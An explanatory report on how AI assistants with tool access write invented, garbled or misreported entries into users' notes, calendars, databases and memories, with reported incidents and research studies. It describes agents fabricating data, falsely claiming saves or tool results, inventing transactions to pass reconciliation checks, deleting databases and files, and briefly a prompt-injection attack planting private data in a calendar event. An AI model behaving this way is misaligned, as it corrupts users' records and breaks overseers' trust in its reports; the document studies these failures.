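# False and garbled entries that AI assistants write into users' apps without their knowledge

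## How an AI assistant writes to a user's apps

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a language model combined with software that lets it act through tools. ChatGPT and Claude began as chat programs, but both can now also create and change notes, calendar events, documents and database rows in the user's apps, and store memories about the user that carry over between conversations. Sometimes the text that ends up in an app is invented, unreadable, or a damaged version of what was there before, and the user does not find out for a long time. How this happens depends on how these programs produce text and where the text goes afterwards.

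A language model is a program that continues text. During training, its developers adjust billions of internal numbers until the program estimates well which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a huge collection of writing. To answer a question, the model produces one piece, adds it to the text, and estimates the next. Later rounds of training reward correct and helpful answers, and current assistants can search the web or open a user's files, so much of what they write is based on a source. But the model generates text the same way with or without a source. When the text in front of it lacks a needed fact, it still produces a likely continuation, which reads as fluently as a true one would. Such plausible but baseless text is usually called hallucination.

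Suppose a user types an aunt's lentil soup recipe into a chat from memory: 300 grams of red lentils, an onion, a litre and a half of stock, cumin, and lemon juice at the end. The user then asks the assistant to save it with the other recipes in a notes app. The message gives no amount for the cumin and no cooking time. Published recipes nearly always give both, and a model trained on thousands of them can easily add "2 tsp" and "25 minutes". The soup may turn out fine, but neither figure came from the conversation, and the aunt may make it differently.

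### Tools and connectors

A model only produces text, and the surrounding software turns some of that text into actions. The software gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a description. The model can respond with a tool call, which is a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments, and the software then carries out the request. The model generates those arguments piece by piece, the same way it generates a chat reply. A made-up cooking time can therefore get into a tool call as easily as into a sentence, and from there into an app.

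A connector gives an assistant permission to read from or write to an outside app. Many connectors follow an open standard that Anthropic created and describes in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*. Anthropic's rules for the standard require every tool to declare whether it only reads data or can modify and delete it. Notion is an app for notes, documents and databases. Once a Notion user authorizes an assistant, the assistant can read and update content the user can access in the chosen workspace, according to Notion's setup guide.

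Anthropic publishes tool lists for the connectors in its directory. Anthropic's *Read and Write Apple Notes* (2025) lists four tools, and Anthropic's *Notion* lists thirteen. Sorted by what they do to the user's data, they fall out like this:

| Effect | Apple Notes | Notion |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `list_notes`, `get_note_content` | `search`, `fetch`, `get-comments`, `get-users`, `get-self`, `get-user` |
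| Create | `add_note` | `create-pages`, `duplicate-page`, `create-database`, `create-comment` |
| Change what exists | `update_note_content` | `update-page`, `update-database`, `move-pages` |

Neither list has a tool called "delete", but an update can remove text by replacing it. Notion's developer documentation page *Update a page's content as markdown* recommends two commands. With `update_content`, the caller quotes an existing passage exactly and supplies a replacement. With `replace_content`, the caller supplies a whole new page, which replaces the old text. Anthropic's list for Apple Notes does not specify whether `update_note_content` replaces a passage or the whole note, and the difference matters a good deal when the note is long.

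These lists also go out of date. Notion's *Supported tools* now covers files, calendars, suggested edits and private memories, none of which are among the thirteen. Speakeasy's *Notion MCP server*, a catalogue entry from a company that sells control software for connectors, includes tools for database views that are missing from Anthropic's list. Anthropic warns that it does not control which tools developers offer and cannot verify that the tools will work as intended or stay the same.

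### The path of one write

Back to the soup. The assistant's software sends the model the conversation so far, along with the descriptions of the available tools. The user need not name the app: in *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities*, Anthropic explains that Claude can bring a connected app into a conversation on its own when it fits the request. Here the model first calls the search tool to find the user's Recipes page, and then has to choose between creating a new page and updating an old one. It chooses to create. In simplified form, the call looks like this:

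```json
{
  "tool": "notion-create-pages",
  "arguments": {
    "parent": { "page_id": "id-of-the-Recipes-page" },
    "properties": { "title": "My aunt's lentil soup" },
    "content": "## Ingredients\n- 300 g red lentils\n- 1 onion\n- 1.5 l stock\n- 2 tsp cumin\n- Lemon juice\n\n## Method\nSimmer for 25 minutes. Add the lemon juice at the end."
  }
}
```

The `parent` argument sets where the page goes, and `properties` holds its title. The recipe itself is one long string in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which `##` opens a heading and a hyphen opens a list item; each `\n` is a line break. The string doesn't mark which parts came from the user and which the model supplied. Notion's description of the update tool, which PolicyLayer reproduces, includes the instruction "Do NOT guess or hallucinate Markdown syntax", but this applies only to formatting and doesn't address guessed content,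 such as a quantity of cumin.

Next, the user may see an approval prompt, which shows the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Whether one appears depends on the product and its settings, and the companies' own documents do not fully agree on this.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings: always ask, allow reading, allow low-risk actions, and allow everything. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, "Allow low-risk actions" is the default unless another setting overrides it. Under this default, ChatGPT approves low-risk actions automatically but may ask for confirmation of riskier ones or refuse them. It is unclear whether adding a recipe counts as low-risk, since OpenAI lists creating or editing a record only as an example of what *may* need extra review. According to OpenAI's stricter *App Security Whitepaper*, ChatGPT requires confirmation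 before every external write, though a company's administrators can choose to have it ask only before important or sensitive actions. At least one user has encountered the stricter behavior. In *Trusted approval policy for repeated connector write actions*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the user complains of having to confirm every change to a Notion page's properties. ChatGPT will therefore probably ask before saving the soup recipe, but a user can't count on it.

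Claude's connectors have three settings, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". Anthropic's checklist for people who build connectors states that read-only tools can run without confirmation at each call, while tools labelled "destructive", which modify or delete data, always prompt for it. A tool that only adds a new note does not clearly fit either description. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the approval modes in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer office tasks. *2.2 Modes and Governance* (2026), a training page for the Mexican company Grupo Salinas, lists these modes. In Manual mode, a connector on "Needs approval" asks the user. In Auto mode, Claude decides about writes after a check for data theft and for hostile instructions hidden in content. In Skip mode, the write goes ahead without any check unless the connector is on "Blocked".

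Developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's platform get a different default. Connector tools need approval before they run, while the agent's built-in tools run freely. An assistant that works in the browser, clicking and typing as a person would, needs no connector. In Claude's Chrome extension, a user can permit all actions on a website at once. Anthropic still requires approval after that for downloads, entering sensitive information and granting authorizations, but not for typing a soup recipe into a notes site.

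Even when a prompt appears, only the user could spot that the cumin has no source, and only if the card shows the full text and the user reads it with the original message in mind. Many people will approve the prompt out of habit. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts probably concern safe, routine commands.

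Once the user or the settings allow the call, the software passes it to Notion's programming interface, which lets other programs use Notion. Notion creates the page and returns a success message. The model receives that message as more text and writes the user a report such as "I've saved your aunt's lentil soup to Recipes."

This last sentence is generated text too, and it usually contains little information about the entry. In a typical example from Anthropic's *Turn text threads to researched notes*, a showcase for the Apple Notes connector, Claude says it has saved a note called "Brownies - Sarah's Party", describes how it arranged the shopping list, and mentions that it noted quantities, but does not list them. A user who reads that reply learns that the note exists and roughly what is in it, but would have to open Notes to find a wrong amount of flour. For financial transactions, OpenAI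 tells users to check the provider's own result or receipt, because a ChatGPT message alone does not establish that the transaction went through. A saved recipe has no receipt, and even proof that it was saved would not show whether its ingredients and amounts are correct.

### What the app checks

Apps can reject bad calls. According to Notion, an attempt to edit a page fails if the connection lacks permission to change content, or if the page doesn't exist or is of a type that the command can't edit. It also fails if the passage to replace is missing from the page, or occurs several times when the caller hasn't asked to replace every occurrence. By default, Notion also refuses an edit that would delete other pages or databases nested inside the page. Several of these checks can catch a model's mistakes. For example, if the user later asks for less cumin and the model misquotes the existing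 line, the edit fails.

All of these checks, however, concern permission and form. Notion can compare the old text with the page, but it has nothing to compare the new text with. OpenAI notes in its whitepaper that an app receives only the information in the specific request ChatGPT sends to it, so Notion doesn't receive the user's message, which gave no cooking time, unless the assistant includes it. Notion can therefore check only that "Simmer for 25 minutes" is permitted text in a permitted place. Similarly, a calendar can reject 31 February, but it can't check whether an appointment is on the day the dentist gave.

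Apps also store text that is true but unwanted, and they store the user's own mistakes. In the brownie showcase, the party grows from about 15 guests to 25, and Anthropic suggests a follow-up request to update the note with 1.5 times the quantities. The right factor is about 1.67. If the first batch served 15, the new one serves 22 or 23, and Apple Notes will store the new quantities without an error message.

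Reading the entry back also won't reveal an error that was already in the arguments, because the stored text will match them exactly. After a successful edit, Notion's interface returns the content of the whole page, with a flag if the page was too long to return in full. An assistant can use this to confirm that the text arrived and that the rest of the page is intact. To find the error, someone has to compare the entry with the user's own words, and no step described so far requires that.

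### A wrong answer and a wrong entry

If the assistant had only repeated the recipe in the chat, "2 tsp cumin" would have appeared on the screen seconds after the user typed "cumin", with the original message a few lines above. Some people would still miss the mistake, but it would be in front of them when they best remember what they meant, and they could correct it by typing one line.

An entry loses those advantages. It stays in the app after the conversation has scrolled away, in the same typeface as everything the user wrote. A year later, the 25 minutes look as trustworthy as the 300 grams. People also treat a note differently from a chat reply, because they wrote it down, or believe they did, so that they would not have to check again.

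The harm a wrong entry does depends heavily on how often the user looks at the place where it is stored. People use a work calendar or current shopping list daily, so they tend to discover a wrong entry there quickly, sometimes by turning up for a meeting that nobody arranged. They may not reopen an entry in old project notes, a customer database or a recipe folder for months, and by then they have forgotten the details that would have exposed the error. How often an entry gets checked depends more on the user's habits than on the software. One Notion workspace can hold both a task board that its owner looks at every morning and a page that its owner never opens again.

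Unlike entries in a user's apps, an assistant's memories are mainly for the assistant to read. OpenAI says that if Memory is on, ChatGPT may create new memories while it works with connected apps, although some sources and app calls block this. From the soup conversation, it might wrongly store that the user cooks for an aunt, then draw on that in later conversations without ever displaying the entry. Users can view and delete stored memories, but they have to open the settings to do so. OpenAI keeps the approval settings for apps separate from the controls for Memory, so choosing "Always ask" for Notion does not limit what ChatGPT remembers. The distinction between memories and app entries is less clear in Notion, whose tools now let an assistant save and recall private memories in the same app as the user's own pages.

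## What counts as an unnoticed false entry, and the reported cases

The invented cumin in the soup recipe is a small example of an unnoticed false entry. A case counts as one if an assistant changed a store, the content it left there is false or garbled, and the user did not know. A store is any place where the user's data persists, such as a notes app, a calendar, a customer database or the assistant's own memory.

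In this report, an entry is false when neither the user's words nor the assistant's sources support it. "2 tsp cumin" therefore counts as false even if the aunt does use two teaspoons, because the assistant had no way of knowing that. An appointment on the wrong day doesn't count if the assistant copied it correctly from a dentist's mistaken email. Checking an entry against the conversation and source documents is often much easier than checking it against the world, and it is the only one of the two checks that separates the assistant's mistakes from other people's.

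Taken strictly, the rule also covers harmless defaults. If a user asks for "dentist, Tuesday at three", the calendar needs an end time, so the assistant enters four o'clock, which the user never mentioned. Most people would hardly call this false, since they know that calendars fill in an hour by default and don't treat the end time as exact. A reader of the recipe has no such reason to discount the 25 minutes of simmering.

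Text is garbled when its characters or words are so damaged that it no longer reads as intended. Damage to older content also counts if it raises no error and the assistant doesn't report it.

The third condition is mostly about the content, since the user may well know that the entry exists, as with the soup recipe. A note that nobody requested makes a better story, but invented details in requested notes are probably much more common, because people request so many notes. The detection delay is the time between a bad write and the user recognizing it as bad.

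### Claimed writes and doubtful authors

Sometimes an assistant says it has saved something when it hasn't. Practically Networked, a technology site, describes how Joe D., a retired software tester, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to organize his prescriptions and diagnoses into a medical profile. When he asked whether Gemini had stored the profile for future conversations, it repeatedly said it had, at one point calling the data "verified and locked". According to Joe, it had saved nothing. The February 2026 dates in his transcript suggest he found this out within a few days, by continuing to ask.

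Coding agents make the same mistake. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (yurukusa, 2026) collects open reports from Claude Code's public bug tracker. In these reports, the model states that a command succeeded or that it wrote a file, when the tool never ran or was cancelled before it finished.

A claimed write, where the assistant says it saved something but didn't, can do more harm than a false entry because the user may throw away the only copy. But it leaves no entry for someone to find when searching the store for suspicious content. If the assistant also records its claim somewhere, for example by adding "medical profile saved" to a project log, that line is a false entry.

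Pixel Envy's *Siri Invented a Calendar Event and Then Hallucinated a Helpful Suggestion* describes a harder case. One morning the blogger's iPhone suggested turning on Do Not Disturb until the end of an 8:30 to 10:00 restaurant reservation that did not exist. The blogger had looked at the restaurant on the booking site OpenTable at perhaps 8:00, on a Mac and without logging in, and guesses that Siri mistook the browsing for a booking. Apple's Calendar app showed the event as a Siri Suggestion, but Fantastical, another calendar app on the phone, did not.

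If Siri had saved an ordinary event, Fantastical would probably have shown it too, so Apple seems to have kept the suggestion apart from the user's own events. But the event lasted long enough for a second feature to read it and offer to silence the phone, so in practice it was already working as a calendar entry, wherever Apple stored it. It is less clear whether an AI assistant, in the sense used here, was responsible. Both devices were running test versions of Apple's software with its new AI features, but simpler programs have been turning people's mail into events for years.

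In December 2022, before assistants had connectors, Google Calendar filled up with events created from unrelated Gmail messages that happened to contain dates. PhoneArena's *Google Calendar bug creates bogus events based on random Gmail content* describes one, an all-day event called "U.S. Financial Privacy Notice", that apparently came from a newsletter. Tava Health's *Managing Gmail Calendar Events* warns therapists that a later Google update may add duplicate or inaccurate events, and recommends hiding them. Strangers can also add events to a calendar by sending invitations. The University of Michigan's *Google: Spam and Phishing Calendar Events* explains how to keep invitations out until the user has responded.

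A stray calendar event is therefore poor evidence on its own. In *Strange Calendar entry on iPhone, cannot delete* (2025), a thread on Apple's support forum, a user finds a blank entry they don't remember making, and the Calendar app crashes whenever they try to delete it. The user wonders whether they entered it by accident. Someone replies that the entry is in a Microsoft Exchange calendar. An assistant could have written it, but nothing in the thread suggests that one did, and no one can tell without provenance, a record of who or what wrote the entry and when.

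### Real content, lost files and errors in plain sight

An assistant can also act without permission but write nothing false. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* concerns a personal assistant that Spear Street Technology was testing privately in San Francisco. Instinct sent emails without its users' consent and kept reading their inboxes after they had revoked its access. Copies of the emails presumably stayed in the users' mailboxes, so the first condition holds, and perhaps the third. But the OECD doesn't report that the emails contained anything untrue.

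Deleting a whole file doesn't count as a false entry, because it leaves no false content behind. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, warned others about what happened when he asked Claude to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* (2026) reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He later recovered them through Dropbox. The case would count if Claude had instead removed three paragraphs from the middle of one lecture, because the rest would still look complete and Baude might have taught from it.

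Content can also go unread for a long time and still be accurate. Claude Code keeps notes about the user and the project in files on the user's computer. In *What Claude Remembers About Me* (cahaseler, 2026), a game developer admits to never having read any of them. This clearly meets the third condition, but it doesn't make the notes wrong.

*Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, by That Privacy Guy, describes a settings file from Anthropic that the blogger found in a Brave browser folder while debugging his own project. He had neither installed the file nor heard of it, and one can object to that, as he does. But the file does not meet two of the conditions for an unnoticed false entry. It held working settings for Claude's browser extension, and the desktop app's ordinary code presumably put it there, with no language model involved.

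Other errors don't count as unnoticed, but only because the user was watching. In *AI is comically bad?*, a complaint on the feedback board of the planning app Tiimo, a user describes asking the app's AI to split one task into two with different times. The user watched it create three copies, all at the same wrong time, and then delete them while reporting that the calendar now had two events. The user also says the AI sometimes puts new events on the following day unless the request includes the word "today". This second error is much easier to miss, for example by someone who adds an event by voice and then puts the phone away.

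Tom's Guide's *Google Home acting "pretty creepy" as users report fake identities* gathers several Reddit reports about Google Home, which runs cameras and other household devices. They date from October 2025, when Google was replacing its older assistant with Gemini. One summary of camera footage read "Michael was seen taking out trash," but no Michael lived in that home. Another user's device reported that a friend, David, had come over and vacuumed the living room. A man who lives alone read a summary of his day that called him Sarah and included a second dog, though he has only one.

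These people saw the errors because Google Home displayed them, so the third condition isn't met. It is unclear whether the first is met, because when the user asked about Michael, the assistant said it had spotted him between October 26 and 27, and that answer might have come from a saved record or been newly invented. If Google keeps such summaries and someone consults them months later to find out who was in the house, the invented visitors would be a more serious problem.

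### Cases that meet all three conditions

The best-known case involves Replit, whose AI agent builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. The story spread because the agent deleted the app's live database, which by SaaStr's count held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Gil reports in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day the agent had also produced fake reports, added people who didn't exist, and begun to overwrite the real database with fake entries. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) adds that the agent created a 4,000-record database of fictional people.

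No report gives both the date the agent wrote a particular fake record and the date Lemkin recognized it as fake. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* dates his post about "fake data, fake reports" to July 17, his eighth day on the project, while The Register places it a day later. The delay was less than two weeks, because the project was no older than that when the press reported on it. Lemkin was also checking unusually closely. SaaStr describes more than 100 hours of work in nine days, which is more time than most people would spend on something like a recipe folder.

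Some of the fictional people may have been test data. Programmers routinely fill test databases with made-up customers, and SaaStr reports that Lemkin's team hadn't realized the app's test and live versions shared a single database, so any test records would have been mixed with real ones. This doesn't excuse the fake reports or the entries that replaced real data. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating test and live databases, which should help with both problems. SaaStr's account covers the deletion at length but never mentions the invented people.

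Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a smaller, better-documented example. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history was too long for the model to process at once. On March 31 it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, and the agent tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its notes then recorded a meeting with security that never took place, in which it was supposedly told that it had been modified to believe it was a real person as an April Fool's joke.

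In this case, the store is the agent's own notes, and the agent added invented content that no one had asked for. Calling anyone the user is a little odd because Claudius kept the notes for its own later use, but the staff running the shop also depended on them. The staff soon learned of the story because the agent also told it to employees. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode. The date may have prompted a kind of joke, but the note would still be false. For a while, Claudius also told customers to pay into a Venmo account it had made up. That was a false message, and it would count as a false entry only if the agent had also saved the account in its notes.

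A third agent wrote to public accounts. Crosley's *The Fabrication Firewall* describes how someone gave Claude Code access to Twitter, GitHub and several publishing sites on February 19, 2026. Over the next 72 hours, it posted invented technical figures on eight platforms. It reported a session of 196,626 tokens (the pieces of text a model works with) as 12 million, and by the third day it was claiming sessions of a trillion. Crosley notes that the agent could publish without review, so the owner probably had not seen the posts beforehand. Strangers could read them, though, which makes errors in public posts more likely to be corrected than errors in a private note.

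The reported case closest to a delay of months comes from a financial technology company in Austin, Texas. Ugochukwu (2026), in *I Watched an AI Agent Fabricate $47,000 in Expenses Before Anyone Noticed*, reviewed the company's expense system in September 2024 but cannot name the company because of a confidentiality agreement. The agent scanned receipts, sorted them and handled approvals. It had worked well in testing, but three months after going live it was generating fake restaurants. One of them, "The Riverside Bistro", had an address that Google Maps showed as a park. An accountant found the problem during a routine reconciliation. The first fake restaurant may have appeared well after the system went live, so the delay may have been much shorter than three months.

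### Accidents and attacks

The false content in all of these cases seems to have been accidental, but someone can also cause a bad entry on purpose. Android Authority (2026) reports that security researchers found that text from an outsider could make Gemini create a calendar event containing the user's private information, and that Google has since added protections.

An entry planted this way fits the definition poorly, because the attacker's text is one of the sources the assistant read. A source may therefore "support" the entry even though the user never wanted it. After an accident, the user can correct the entry and check others like it, but an attack also requires someone to find the text that caused the entry and determine what else the assistant did after reading it.

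The entry alone may not show which of the two happened, and asking the assistant may not help. *When Your AI Pair Programmer Starts Making Sh\*t Up*, by therealjhuber, describes how Claude told a programmer it had found hostile instructions in a file, then admitted that it had invented them. Fourteen minutes later it reported the same attack again and asked what to do about it. The programmer answered in good faith, choosing to investigate, and only then asked whether the attack was real. Claude replied that it had hallucinated it. If the first report had gone into a security log, a colleague could later have spent a day looking for an intruder.

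### The strength of the record

The reported delays are mostly short:

| Reported by | Where the content appeared | What was wrong | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI is comically bad?* | Planning app | Three copies of a task at the wrong time | None | The user watched it happen |
| Tom's Guide | Home summaries | Invented people and chores | Little or none | Users read the summaries |
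| Pixel Envy | Apple's Calendar app | A restaurant reservation | Two hours at most | The phone made a suggestion based on it |
| Anthropic | Shop agent's notes | A meeting with security staff | Apparently under a day | The agent repeated the story to employees |
| Gil and The Register | App database | Fictional people | Under two weeks | The user worked in the app every day |
| Ugochukwu | Expense system | Fictional restaurants | Three months at most | An accountant reconciled the books |

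Nearly all of this evidence rests on single accounts. Lemkin, Joe D. and the Reddit users described what happened to them, sometimes with screenshots or parts of a transcript, but rarely with logs that show what the assistant wrote and when. Project Vend is the strongest case because Anthropic ran the agent and could read its notes, but it was an office experiment with a model that is now old. The Austin story depends on one writer and an unnamed company. AlgeriaTech mentions a team that used Claude for quarterly board presentations for months before discovering that the numbers were invented, but this is second-hand and the team is anonymous, so it is weak evidence.

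The assistants' own explanations are little help in understanding what happened. Fortune and others repeat the Replit agent's statement that it had panicked when it saw empty query results, but the same agent told Lemkin that he could not recover the database, and he then recovered it. Joe D. rightly regards Gemini's eventual confession that it had been "placating" him as one more answer that the model predicted he would like.

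Incident databases can introduce further errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) describes the data loss as permanent, but Fortune, The Register and SaaStr all report that Lemkin recovered the data. It also presents the fake data as an attempt to cover up the deletion, but Gil reports that the agent was inventing people days earlier. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated. Larger collections, such as the 290 public reports of agents misusing files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), draw mainly on coding tools.

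There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case of someone opening a notes app or a calendar after half a year and finding something an assistant had invented. This is only weak evidence that it rarely happens, because to report such a case, a person has to come across the entry, realize that it is false, and suspect the assistant. The iPhone user with the blank calendar entry found it but wondered whether their own typing had caused it.

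Some reports also go through private channels. Joe D. sent his to Google's program for AI security flaws, and Google replied that the behavior was "one of the most common issues reported" to the program. Under the program's rules, a false statement within a user's own session is not a vulnerability, so Google handles it as product feedback.

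## How invented content gets stored

AI assistants invented both the cumin in the soup recipe and the fictional restaurants in the Austin expense system, but probably for different reasons. The user's soup message lacked a detail that recipes normally have, and the assistant probably guessed it. The expense agent was scanning receipts and may have made up a restaurant when it couldn't read a receipt. Different causes leave different errors for someone to find later. A guess tends to put one wrong field in an otherwise sound entry, a failed read can leave the whole entry without a basis, and a mix-up between records puts accurate text under another person's name.

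### A required field and no answer for it

Many tools have required arguments, and the software rejects a call that leaves one out. Suppose a salesperson tells an assistant to add Priya Nair, whom they met at a trade fair, to the customer database. Each row needs an industry from a fixed list, and the salesperson hasn't mentioned one. The assistant can ask, or it can guess "Manufacturing" because the fair was for manufacturers. If it guesses, the row looks exactly like the ones a colleague filled in after a phone call.

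*PhantomFill* (2026) tests how models respond when there is no evidence for an answer, changing only the answer format. When a form had required fields and no way to say "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5 and all nine smaller open models tested invented an answer every time. When every field offered that option, GPT-5.5 always chose it.

The 100% partly results from the test's design. If a field accepts only a fixed set of ratings and there is nothing to rate, any valid value is an invention. Comparing fields within one form is more informative. GPT-5.5 filled in a required customer sentiment rating in all 20 trials but never invented a customer quotation. The quotation field accepted free text, so the model wrote a disclaimer there instead. In a customer database, the category and status columns may therefore be less reliable than the free-text notes.

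An assistant working in an app can usually ask the user for a missing value before making the call, instead of inventing one. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, includes a grading guide for this situation. An agent passes if it asks for the missing value, infers it correctly from context, or explains what is missing. It fails if it makes a value up or assumes an important one without saying so.

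*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist but wasn't told which company. The agent guessed Apple, looked up the symbol, and added AAPL. When the user later named Zeta Corp, the agent added ZETA without removing AAPL. This example shows how a guess can stay stored after the user supplies the missing information, though a single case can't show how often this happens. Because Apple is a common stock to find on a watchlist, the user might never wonder how it got there.

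### The wrong record

To change an existing row, page or event, an assistant has to pass its identifier, usually a number or a string of letters and digits. Suppose a database holds two customers called Anna Berg, and the user says that Anna has moved to Leeds. The assistant finds both records and updates the wrong one. The new address matches what the user said word for word, so comparing it with the conversation doesn't reveal the error. Both customers' addresses are now wrong, because the record for the Anna who moved still shows her old one.

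Models also invent identifiers. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent for factory data whose tools accepted any text as an identifier. Asked about defects at the bonding station, the agent invented a plausible code for the station. The query matched no rows, so the agent concluded that there had been no defects and reported that quality was excellent. In a controlled test of 72 tool calls, the model, Qwen3-32B, invented 43% of the identifiers.

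Those calls only read data. When an assistant writes data, a made-up identifier often does no harm, because an app such as Notion returns an error if the page doesn't exist. The identifier is dangerous if it happens to belong to something else, which is presumably more likely in a database that numbers its customers 1042, 1043 and 1044 than in one that uses long random strings.

Better models don't necessarily solve this as quickly as they solve other tool errors. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, inserted a faulty tool call into the middle of a task and measured how much less often the agent finished it. An empty argument lowered completion by about 5 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and by only 0.2 for one ten times larger. A wrong value lowered it by 13.6 points for the small model and 13.0 for the large one. These models are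 several generations old, and the strongest one in the test, GPT-4o, lost only 2.4 points to wrong values, so the sizes of the drops are weak evidence about current assistants. But the contrast has a plausible cause that newer models don't remove. An empty argument often produces an error message, whereas a valid value that belongs to the wrong record produces a normal result.

### Data that replaces a failed read

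A user asks an assistant to go through a folder of receipts and put the March total in a spreadsheet. The tool it uses to read the folder returns only half of the receipts and no error. The assistant adds those up correctly and writes the incomplete total next to "March".

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, deliberately caused failures of this kind. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a small web server, with a fault in one tool per run. In 17% of the 2,100 runs, the agent ended by stating a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. The rate ranged from about 6% for DeepSeek-V4 to 26% for the smallest Llama model, but the kind of fault made more difference than the model. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38% of runs ended this way. When the tool denied access to a file, 15% did, and in 78% the agent reported the problem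 or gave no result.

In one run, the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" as 32,000, when the real figure was 48,750. It had received half of the rows and added them correctly, so the only invented part was the claim that the total covered all rows.

Kaynar and colleagues found little sign that agents try repeatedly, fail, and then make something up. In 554 of the 609 runs where a tool returned partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the call at most once. It seems simply to have accepted the first result. An added instruction never to fabricate values lowered the overall rate of false answers from 17% to 14%, but did not lower the rate when the data was partial. This fits the same explanation, because an agent that hasn't detected a gap has no reason to apply the instruction.

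Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, found an even sharper divide with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They asked for one exact value, such as an account balance, and made sure that the tool never supplied it. With a typical business prompt, the model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" but had replaced the value with a redaction mark, 45% of answers were dishonest, including some that repeated the redaction mark as if it were the value. In a spreadsheet, an invented balance of $4,182.30 is harder to recognize as a problem than a balance of "[REDACTED]".

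The two studies seem to disagree about truncated data, which was the worst case for Kaynar and colleagues but led to dishonest answers only 3.5% of the time for Sethi and colleagues. The difference is probably due to where the data was cut. Sethi and colleagues cut the result off before the requested value, so the value was visibly missing. Kaynar and colleagues left rows in place that could still produce an answer.

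An empty result can also mislead. *SilentProbe* (2026) tested agents on the programming interfaces of real services, and 94 of its test runs ended with zero rows returned. The agents tried another search term in 11 of these and never recovered the data. In 41% of cases they told the user there was nothing to find, and in 12% they supplied a figure of their own. One model answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a number that came from its training and not from the service. Most responses included some caution, which helps in a chat but can be lost when the answer is saved, because a spreadsheet column for the number of engineers has no room for it.

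These three studies graded answers, not saved entries. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring saved entries. Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks in which something essential was broken or missing. In some tasks, the agent had to download a document, save it under a given name and then use it, but had no working way to download anything. Several models wrote a document themselves, saved it and reported a successful download. Guo and colleagues counted this only if neither the agent's reply nor the file hinted that the content was artificial. In a simpler test, where the agents couldn't open a file, they answered without mentioning the problem between 27.5% (GPT-4.1) and 97.5% (Kimi K2) of the time.

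These percentages apply only after something has gone wrong. If a connector returns incomplete data once in a thousand reads, even a 38% rate of false answers would produce fewer than four false answers per ten thousand reads. None of the four studies measured how often consumer apps fail this way.

### Figures that make a total balance

The treasurer of a small club asks an assistant to match the accounts to the bank statement. The two differ by 45 euros, so the assistant invents an entry, "Sundries, 45.00", to make them match.

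Penrose, an AI research company in New York, found a larger version of this in AccountingBench, a test in which models kept a real software company's books using a year of its financial data. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later the balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

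The models had been passing reconciliation checks. A discussion on frontpage, a site that mirrors the Hacker News forum, quotes Penrose explaining that a model could satisfy the checks by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this, but a check that compares two totals can't distinguish a missing payment from an invented one of the same size. Human bookkeepers also invent entries to make totals match, often enough that accountants have a name for them, plug entries.

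It isn't clear how much of the half million came from invented transactions. Public Accountant also mentions wrong categories, and transactions that models recorded before they understood the source data and then struggled to correct. The models date from mid-2025, so the size of the error is mainly of historical interest. But an assistant still has an incentive to invent transactions wherever it has to pass a check that covers only the total.

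A total can also be wrong when the entries above it are correct. *FinBalance* (2026) gave six models bundles of business documents to turn into accounting entries and a balance sheet. The best model got the final sheet exactly right 46% of the time. *FinBalance* also calculated a balance sheet from each model's own entries. For four of the models, the share of correct sheets differed by 26 to 41 percentage points between the reported sheets and the calculated ones. Unless a model uses a calculator or a spreadsheet formula, the total it writes may not equal the sum of its entries.

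### Inferences saved as facts

The remaining routes are clearest in assistants' memories, where the software condenses a conversation into short statements about the user. Someone asks ChatGPT for "bands like Nirvana", and it stores "User likes Nirvana." That is probably true, but the person might be buying a present for a nephew, and the entry doesn't include the original request.

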